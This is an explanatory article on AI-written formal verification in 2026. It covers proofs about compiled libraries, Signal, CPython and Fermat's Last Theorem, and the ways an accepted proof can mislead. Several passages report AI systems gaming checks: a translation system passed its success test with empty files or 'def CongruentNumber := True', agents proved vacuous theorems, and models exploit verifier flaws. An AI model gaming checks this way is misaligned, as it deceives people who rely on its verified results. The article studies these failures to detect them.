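Two benchmarks take their tasks from existing verification projects. VeruSAGE has 849 proof-only tasks from Rust systems. Dalek Bench, which the MIT thesis introduces, comes from a project to verify `curve25519-dalek`, a Rust cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal. Its tasks require Lean proofs that fit into the whole repository. The thesis calls the preliminary results weak and attributes this partly to its own agent, which needed a better way to judge progress on a proof and clearer rules for using its tools.

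The thesis dates from May 2026, and the models in the Lean4Commit0 tests are older than Opus 5.5. Newer models would probably score higher on both, but we can't infer from the results on single functions how much higher. Asymptotic does not yet know how well its results carry over to its customers' Rust libraries, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

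## Proofs about whole programs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs, written by Claude, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that verifying real software no longer takes years of expert work. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are functions a test program uses to call a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each one that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorems are about a formal model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.

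The proofs are about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the same project, so the two counts may cover different files.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzz test runs a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. All 123 libraries already had such tests as part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. The fuzzer produces the bytes, and a short function written for the test passes them to the library. This invented example does the library's work itself:

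```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t name[16];
  if (size < 1) return 0;
  size_t n = data[0];
  if (n > size - 1) return 0;
  memcpy(name, data + 1, n);
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte of the input gives the length of a name. The function checks that the input contains at least that many more bytes, then copies them into `name`, which has room for 16.

A fuzzer calls this function with one input after another. The theorem makes the same claim about all of them at once:

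For every input d shorter than 64 MB, running the compiled program on d ends in a normal exit.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them.

Starting from fuzz tests also avoids much of the work of writing specifications. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and the existing tests already determine which functions to call and how. OpenNET reports that the conversion from test to specification was automatic.

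### When a proof gets stuck

To prove the theorem, the model has to show that every memory access stays within memory the program may use. In the example, the copy is safe only if n is at most 16, but the code ensures only that n is at most `size - 1`, so the proof can't continue.

In this case the program is wrong. When an input starts with the byte 17, followed by 17 more bytes, the program writes past the end of `name`. The model can run the program on that input to confirm the bug, add a check that n is at most 16, and resume the proof on the corrected code.

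In a larger program, the code might be right because another function has already rejected names longer than 16 bytes. The model then has to find that check and prove that the limit still holds when the program reaches the copy. As with the search tree, the model has to find an invariant, but the two functions may be thousands of instructions apart.

A fuzzer would soon find the bug in this short example. If the program reached the copy only after a 32-bit checksum matched, random inputs would reach it about once in 4.3 billion tries, but the proof would still get stuck at the same place. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

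### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

In one case from Anthropic, 391 lines of C needed some 630,000 lines of Rocq, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is so high largely because the proof is about the compiled program, which is far larger than its source code suggests. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

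If the small program's binary is that size, it has 46 instructions for each line of C. A compiler seldom produces that many, so most of the instructions probably come from the standard C library, which supplies functions such as memory allocation. The proof has to cover the library code too, because a crash there would also crash the program.

Compiled code also lacks the structure that makes source code easier to reason about. An array becomes a range of addresses, and a variable may move between a register and the stack. The proof must state where each piece of data is and show that writing to one piece leaves the others unchanged. In Rust source code, a verifier can get much of this information from the ownership rules, which are absent from the binary.

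Such a proof doesn't need to be short, either. Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, only the proof's existence matters in theory. In practice, a very complicated proof can make the checker run out of memory.

The extra length allows the theorem to also rule out crashes that a faulty compiler might introduce. But it applies to the RISC-V binary, and most people run these libraries on other processors. In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 had started a similar project for x86, the instruction set of most PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 makes the task. Both projects have to deal with `strcmp`, the standard string-comparison function. In musl, the small C library used in the RISC-V work, `strcmp` has 14 instructions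 with 4 jumps. The version that glibc, the usual Linux library, uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps.

After about six weeks, Zellic published a Lean proof covering every run of one x86 program from start to exit. The theorem assumes a particular processor and an operating system on which memory requests never fail. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins.

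### Stronger properties than the absence of crashes

A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out logic bugs. The function above would satisfy the no-crash theorem even if it only returned 0, and a library that reads XML could drop every second entry without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such bugs as violations of a program's implicit rules, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

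Some projects have proved not only that code doesn't crash, but that it follows a standard. In the same work as the no-crash proofs, Claude proved this for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format. Microsoft verifies new Rust code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, against the standards for the algorithms. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the company's teams turn the standard into a formal specification, translate the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, and use AI agents to help with the proofs.

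*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these projects, in which a team at Google DeepMind and Google proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's encryption code at the level of machine instructions. One property, forward secrecy, means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means a conversation becomes secure again after an attacker loses access. These properties are global in a strong sense because they concern whole conversations and everything an attacker might do.

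An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. A person could review those 26,000 lines, though not quickly.

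The proofs apply to a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not to all of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes. However, the encryption code in that program is unmodified.

### A Python interpreter with seven planted bugs

Anthropic and Theorem also tried verification on new code. They had AI write an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. An interpreter is hard to verify because its input is a program, so the proof has to cover every program in the supported part of Python.

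To compare proof with testing, they planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five, and the proof caught all seven.

Random tests can miss a bug that few programs trigger, such as the overflow at −2^63 in the repaired `negateKeys`, but a proof has to cover every program.

Seven bugs are a small sample, and the proof could catch them only because the formal description covered the behavior they broke. The proof would accept a bug that was also in the description. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation of Python. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves up to about 850 programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. Random testing did badly at finding the planted bugs, but it provided evidence that the formal description matches the Python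 people use, which the proof could not do.

### Formalizing CPython

The new interpreter was written along with its proof, but CPython already existed. It consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large standard library, with no precise written definition of what it should do. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean about CPython, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

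The agents handled each function in four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and its arithmetic.
2. The copy and the real Python run on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. If they disagree, the agent corrects the copy.
3. The agent states something that should always be true of the function and proves it. If the statement turns out to be false, the agent proves that instead.
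4. A second agent compares the work with the original and tries to find fault with it.

One of the functions counts the numbers in a Python `range`. For a range from `lo` up to but not including `hi`, with a positive step, the formula is 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step, rounding the division down. The range from 0 to 10 in steps of 3 contains 1 + 9/3 = 4 numbers, which are 0, 3, 6 and 9. If `lo` and `hi` are the smallest and largest signed 64-bit values and the step is 1, hi − 1 − lo is 2^64 − 2, which is too large for a signed 64-bit number. The C code therefore uses unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around at 2^64 and gives the right count here. The Lean copy wraps around in the same way. The proof shows that the count is right in every case, and it covers this function, a slower one that handles bigger numbers, and the code that chooses between them.

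Most of the difficulty lay in getting useful theorems. Andrews and Zhang first asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed. A typical weak theorem was "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero", which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function would also satisfy the theorem, and doesn't count the function if it would.

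Fixing a weak proof often meant making the copy more realistic, for example by letting a user's code raise an error halfway through an operation. The table shows how many functions in four of the files had passed after each round of review.

| File | Functions reviewed | Accepted after each round |
|---|---|---|
| `typeobject.c` | 142 | 0, 2, 41, 130, 135 |
| `abstract.c` | 43 | 9, 41 |
| `rangeobject.c` | 33 | 19, 33 |
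| `enum.py` | 39 | 21, 30, 35, 34, 33, 34, 29, 36, 37 |

The numbers for `enum.py` sometimes fall because the reviewer could find that an accepted proof was wrong about the real Python. That proof and everything that relied on it then no longer counted as accepted.

By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered 16% of CPython. It covered 35% of the code for built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary Python code.

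The CPython proofs are weaker evidence about global properties than the Signal proofs. Each theorem covers every input to a function or a small group of functions, but together the theorems do not yet show that the whole interpreter behaves correctly. They also apply to Lean copies of the code, which could differ from CPython in untested cases.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A proof about a whole program needs thousands of lemmas that fit together, and several agents usually have to work on them at once. The best-documented example of such a collaboration comes from mathematics. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating it into Lean, where a computer can check it, would take years. In August 2026, Claude did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's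 *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

Claude's first attempts at Fermat's theorem failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state, including what they had already proved, and stopped working together effectively. The whole proof was far too long for any one agent to consider at once.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed by a group at Columbia University. It keeps the plan outside any agent's memory, as a graph of theorem statements linked by their dependencies. An agent picks an unproved statement and attaches a proof once Lean accepts it. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so an agent can use a theorem without loading its proof, and Lean has less to recompile after a change. Each statement also has a plain English description, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

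The statements serve the same purpose as function signatures in Rust, so the arrangement works only if they are right. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

The agents also checked one another's plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's proof depended on a false claim about the denominators in certain series. The second agent checked this, agreed and dropped its approach. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another had expected to take a few days depended on a theorem that was expected to take months.

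People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and none of the mathematics. Two independent programs checked the finished proof, and one confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The 11 days do not include the failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The agents also built on Mathlib and two earlier projects about Fermat's theorem, and they had a detailed human proof to follow. Someone verifying a program rarely has a textbook that explains why the program is correct.

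### What large proofs cost

People wrote the original proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 by hand, which took a lot of work. Langley cites a retrospective by the kernel's developers, who spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and implementing the kernel, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. The 391-line example has about 80 times as much proof per line as seL4. The comparison is uneven, because seL4's original proof shows that the C code follows a full specification, while the newer one shows only that a compiled program doesn't crash. But it suggests that the length of a proof is no longer a good measure of the human effort it takes, because people no longer have to write it.

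Models older than those used for Fermat's theorem have reduced the time people spend on proofs. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, reports that the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

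Anthropic reports that the proof of Fermat's theorem took about six billion output tokens, including everything the agents wrote and then discarded. This averages about 460 tokens per line of the final proof, or 200,000 per theorem. The run used an internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so there is no list price. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $150,000, or $5 per theorem, and the text the agents read would add to that.

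Smaller results already cost much less. Three Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which concerns writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days using only their personal subscriptions. Asymptotic's proofs about single functions typically cost about a dollar each. A newer small model succeeded in the same tests, which suggests that prices are falling, but we can't tell how fast from the large projects because they prove such different things.

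A proof may need repairs when someone changes the program or compiles it with a newer compiler, because instructions can change throughout the binary. The seL4 developers had to structure their proofs carefully to limit this work. Langley expects careful structuring to matter less if models can repair proofs easily.

### What this means for typed functional code

The results from late 2026 show that the strongest models can prove global properties of real programs, at least when they have a proof checker, a clear statement to prove and a large budget. This refutes the claim that models can't do so. Proving a program correct is still much more work than writing it, so antonvs was right that it is harder.

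They are also relevant to the claim about types. Lean and Rocq are typed functional languages with stricter type systems than Haskell's, and their checkers accept a proof only if every part has the right type. A model that produces millions of accepted lines of Lean can therefore write well-typed code at that scale. In the Fermat project, the agents also chose most of the definitions and intermediate statements themselves, which is a little like designing a type schema.

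The agents had a fixed goal and a published proof that suggested how to divide it up. But programmers designing types for an ordinary program, such as an online shop, have to choose types that will still fit when the requirements change. None of the large proofs above is about a big Haskell program. Most concern C, which has simple types, or machine code, which has none. The verified Rust code in SymCrypt comes closer, but published standards already define what it must compute.

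A compiler is another verification target with rich internal structure. The investment firm Paradigm built one called Solidus for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Harmonic's system Aristotle wrote the proofs. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports that no human read or wrote any of the compiler's code, but the work was far from fully automated. The part that would translate Solidity, the language most Ethereum programmers use, does not exist yet, partly because Solidity had no formal definition. Paradigm had to write one first and expects it to have gaps.

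Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right formal models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with that work, but the CPython project supports their claim. Its agents produced correct proofs from the start but needed repeated reviews to produce useful theorems. Tolmach and Klaus also describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize an existing software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed real bugs, but this did not show that the rest of the code was correct.

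## What an accepted proof does not establish

An accepted proof shows that a formal model of a program meets its specification, provided the proof checker is sound and every assumption is true. The program can still be wrong if the specification doesn't express what people wanted, if the model differs from the code that runs, or if something in the trusted base is faulty.

### A sorting specification that the empty list satisfies

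Dafny accepts this method:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the result be larger than a later one. An empty list meets this condition because it has no elements. If the specification also included the missing postcondition, `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, Dafny would reject the method, because an empty result violates it for every non-empty input.

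A bad precondition can make the stronger postcondition worthless. If the method also had `requires |a| < 0`, Dafny would accept any body, because no list has a negative length. This mistake would become apparent when Dafny tried to verify the first caller, because it could never prove the precondition. A precondition that `a` must already be in ascending order is harder to notice. A method that returns its input unchanged would then meet the specification, and every caller that passes a sorted list would satisfy the precondition.

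### Verified programs without a postcondition

Sometimes the specification is missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes each program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of exercises, making ten attempts at each exercise. The last two rows of the table give shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

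| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It has at least one postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| A postcondition refers to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For the large majority of these programs, Dafny proved only general properties, such as that the program terminates and never reads past the end of a list. The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example method had no postcondition, only sample calls with their expected results. Dafny assumes during verification that the calls return those results, and the program checks them only when it runs. Opus 4.7 followed this example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting acceptance rates alone, not the original system.

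Most of the programs were right on ordinary inputs, and 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's own tests. Only 77.4% passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed at least one of the stricter tests.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the row above it. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a named specification. For example, `r == 2 * x` fully specifies a doubling function. Conversely, a postcondition can refer to a named definition that is true of every output.

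Their own seven-agent system rejects any component whose postconditions lack such a reference. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs for one Rust benchmark (11%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 for the LeetCode part of VeriContest (15%). Possible causes include a weak specification, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and an incorrect test.

Weak specifications seem common even when the program is correct. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full check, which compares the precondition with a reference and tests the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs.

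### Sound and complete specifications

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways a generated specification can match a trusted reference. A specification accepts an input-output pair if the output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition. The generated specification is sound if the reference accepts every pair that the generated one accepts, and complete if it accepts every pair that the reference accepts. If it is both sound and complete, it is equivalent to the reference.

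In the next table, the reference applies to every list of whole numbers. It requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order.

| Generated specification | Mistake | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is ascending | Accepts [] for the input [2, 1] | no | yes |
| The reference postcondition, but only for inputs that are already ascending | Accepts every output for the input [2, 1] | no | yes |
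| The reference postcondition, and the output has no repeated elements | Rejects [1, 2, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2] | yes | no |
| The output is ascending and has no repeated elements | Makes both the first and the third mistake | no | no |

An incomplete specification can make a correct program fail verification, so somebody is likely to notice, but an unsound one causes no error message. In an example from Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepted [9].

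The researchers had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in Verus. They then applied three checks to 7,081 files that Verus had accepted:

- Verus tried to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition always is. It succeeded for 104 files.
- Sample inputs and outputs, some of them deliberately wrong, exposed a problem in 1,672 files.
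- Verus tried to prove the specification equivalent to the reference. It rejected at least part of that proof for 3,765 files.

Only 2,995 files (42.3%) passed all three checks, but the other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong. For 2,083 of them, the only evidence of a fault was a failed equivalence proof, and a solver can fail to prove a true statement. Another 296 had unfinished checks. About 1,700 files, or 24% of the total, had stronger evidence against them, either a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity. Only 1.5% of files had outright vacuous specifications, a far smaller share than the programs without postconditions in Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, so the task setup seems to matter a lot.

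The share of files that Verus accepted was also a poor guide to which model wrote better specifications. DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama's on the same tasks, but its specifications were not clearly more likely to be equivalent to the reference specifications.

Sometimes the reference specification was at fault. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. One, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for that task, from five models, did require it. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

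### Lean statements that compile but mean something else

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the theorem expresses what the user meant. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic system for translating mathematics into Lean that repeatedly passed its own success test without translating the mathematics properly. In the first run, all five files were empty, and they passed because an empty file compiles. After the developers required at least one real declaration, the system produced `def CongruentNumber := True`, which compiles but captures none of the mathematics. Later versions of the test accepted a file with a correct definition but nothing to evaluate, an unfinished proof, and a theorem with half its statement missing.

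Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and see compiler errors, produced Lean translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted the translations as faithful for only 57.7% of the statements. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and agreed that 54 were wrong.

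One wrong translation was of the claim that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but lacks the identity. The translated statement is therefore false, and anyone who tried to prove it would find out. Another translation replaced a condition about loops with one that always holds, and a mistake of that kind need not make a proof fail.

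Compiler feedback widened the gap between the number of translations that compiled and the number that were faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them as unfaithful. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The number of faithful translations still rose from 45 to 127, but in fixing errors the model also produced valid Lean that no longer had the intended meaning.

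Newer models have mostly closed this gap for textbook mathematics. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and a GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83%. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations, they found only 4 real errors. In most of the other cases, the judge was wrong or the textbook statement was defective. However, Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations, nobody reviewed the accepted ones, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training.

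The same judge's rejections become less reliable as the translations improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, the figure falls to 8%.

### Specifications for programs

A description of a program often leaves conditions unstated, while a textbook theorem is precise. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces into Verus specifications. The researchers extended Verus so that a specification can run as a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's solutions.

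In a simplified example, a program must return the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is absent. A specification can wrongly forbid repeated numbers, allow unsorted lists, rule out −1 as an answer, or accept any position of k instead of the first. With the last error, a search that returns the second or third of three equal entries would pass verification.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs for 76.6% of the problems, so many of the failing ones failed only because they also accepted an invalid input or an incorrect output. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems with a single correct answer per input for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model had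 solved 153 of them in Python, so it usually understood the problem well enough to write the program.

Asking a language model to review the specification catches many of these errors, but not all. GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications in which test cases had already exposed a concrete error, and it passed 49 of them (26%). A different model might do better, though Zhang and colleagues warn that different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

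A model can also write a specification that fits faulty code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models contest problems with C programs, 500 correct and 903 wrong, without telling them which were wrong. The models had to write specifications for Frama-C, a C verifier. For the wrong programs, each model's specifications matched the problem only about a quarter of the time.

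With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted only 33 of the 903 faulty programs. In 27 of those cases, the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem asked for. But the verifier also accepted only 126 of the 500 correct programs, so 33 of its 159 acceptances (21%) were wrong. Nearly two thirds of the programs in the study were faulty, and the share of wrong acceptances would be lower in practice if fewer were. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, and many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for their automatic classification.

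Models sometimes specify the intended behavior correctly but still fail verification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) found that models preserved the intended behavior in 92% of preconditions and postconditions for C functions, but VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic, verified only 31.4% of the functions. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of separation-logic verifiers, including their syntax and rules for describing memory. The task was easier than writing a specification from scratch because the input already described what each function should do, in English or in VeriFast's notation.

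### A formal model of the wrong system

Even a perfect specification helps little if the proof is about something other than the code that runs. The no-crash theorems about C libraries, for example, depend on a formal model of Linux on RISC-V. For systems with many threads or servers, engineers often write the formal model in TLA+. The model lists the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that change them, and a program called TLC explores the states the model can reach.

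*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write such a formal model from a system's source code. Its simplest example is a spinlock, which makes threads wait in a loop until a shared resource is free. The formal model records whether the lock is taken and what each thread is doing, and its main invariant is that at most one thread holds the lock. The benchmark has eleven systems, four of them from the Asterinas operating system.

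To compare a formal model with the code, the researchers record real runs of the system and split each recording into steps. A step consists of the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it. TLC then checks whether the formal model allows each step.

In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, nearly all the formal models that newer language models wrote had correct syntax, but they averaged about 46% for agreement with the real system and 41% for satisfying the expected invariants. On the invariants, the weakest language model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. Scores were high for simple locks and much lower for distributed systems.

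The language models often reproduced textbook descriptions instead of modeling the code. When the researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database, it wrote one that closely followed the published paper on Raft, the protocol Etcd uses to keep its servers in agreement. That paper doesn't describe how Etcd splits the protocol into steps.

Claude Sonnet made two such mistakes with ZooKeeper, a system in which servers vote to choose a leader:

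- A real ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. The formal model kept all of them. If a server votes for A and then switches to C, the formal model still counts the vote for A.
- When a real server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. The formal model ignored the message.

Because of the second mistake, the formal model never reaches states that real elections pass through all the time, so a proof about the model could succeed even if the real system fails in one of those states. Extra behavior in the model is less dangerous. If the model can do everything the system does and more, a proof that it never reaches a bad state also holds for the system, although the proof may fail even when the system is fine.

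These scores understate what coding agents can do. According to the SIGOPS article, Claude Code and Codex are already good at this task, and Specula, an agent built by the article's own team, gets full scores for agreement and invariants on all the current tasks. But a full score covers only the steps that occurred in the recorded runs. In one case, the runs never used a particular kind of lock request, so the test could not assess it. The blog post *SysMoBench* (2026) adds that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, so success on them may not carry over to other systems.

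### Axioms and unfinished proofs

A proof in Lean can rest on statements that nobody has proved. Lean compiles a file that contains the placeholder `sorry` with only a warning. A user can also declare any statement as an axiom, and one false axiom is enough to prove everything:

```lean
axiom shift (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n

theorem oops : 0 = 1 := (shift 0).symm
```

The axiom is false for 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 0 − 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1. The axiom therefore implies that 1 equals 0, and any other statement follows from that. The axiom looks harmless because subtracting 1 and adding it back changes no other natural number.

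Lean makes such assumptions easy to find. The command `#print axioms oops` lists `shift`, even if many lemmas lie between the axiom and the theorem. It reports an unfinished proof as the axiom `sorryAx`. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. In Dafny and Verus, a script can search the source code for `assume` and similar constructs that bypass verification, as several of the benchmark systems do.

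### A bug in Lean's kernel

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking, and it can have bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026, and Leo de Moura published a postmortem on it in August. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, rejects two opposite views of Lean proofs as too simple. Some people treat every theorem with Lean code as certain. Others think a Lean proof is weak evidence, because Lean has had one soundness bug and may have more, and AI systems will exploit any flaw that gets their work accepted.

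Mathematicians and programmers would probably not trigger a kernel bug by accident, because doing so usually takes strange code that they have no reason to write. A model that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to produce such code. The usual protection is to also run an independent checker, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A false theorem would then be accepted only if its proof triggered flaws in both the kernel and the checker.

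### Code outside the proof

Fuzzing found two bugs in a program verified in Lean, both outside what the proof covered. A proof establishes specific properties of specific functions, but the program people run also contains other code.

The theorem about the compression program lean-zip shows where such limits lie. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says that an AI converted the C library zlib to Lean, got it through the test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input. By itself, the theorem that decompression restores the original data leaves several things open:

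- It covers every file that someone compresses, but not every file that someone tries to decompress. An attacker can write a damaged file that no compressor would produce.
- It doesn't say that the compressed file is smaller. Two functions that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy it.
- It is about functions in Lean's logic. The program also relies on Lean's compiler and on a runtime library, written mostly in C and C++, that manages memory.

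More theorems can cover the first two points. The third is harder, which is one reason some of the largest projects prove theorems about compiled machine code instead.

### Checking Lean code written by AI

The first test the Xena post recommends before relying on AI-written Lean is to read the final theorem and compare it with the claim in ordinary language. In the post's example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct statement requires a, b and c to be positive. Nobody could prove the false version, so this error would come to light. A true statement that is weaker than the claim is a bigger problem because it can have a valid proof.

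Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

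Comparing the statements can take a lot of work when they depend on new definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines not yet in Lean's main library. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

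The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the list of groups would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning is weaker for ordinary software, where leaving something out of a specification usually makes the proof easier.

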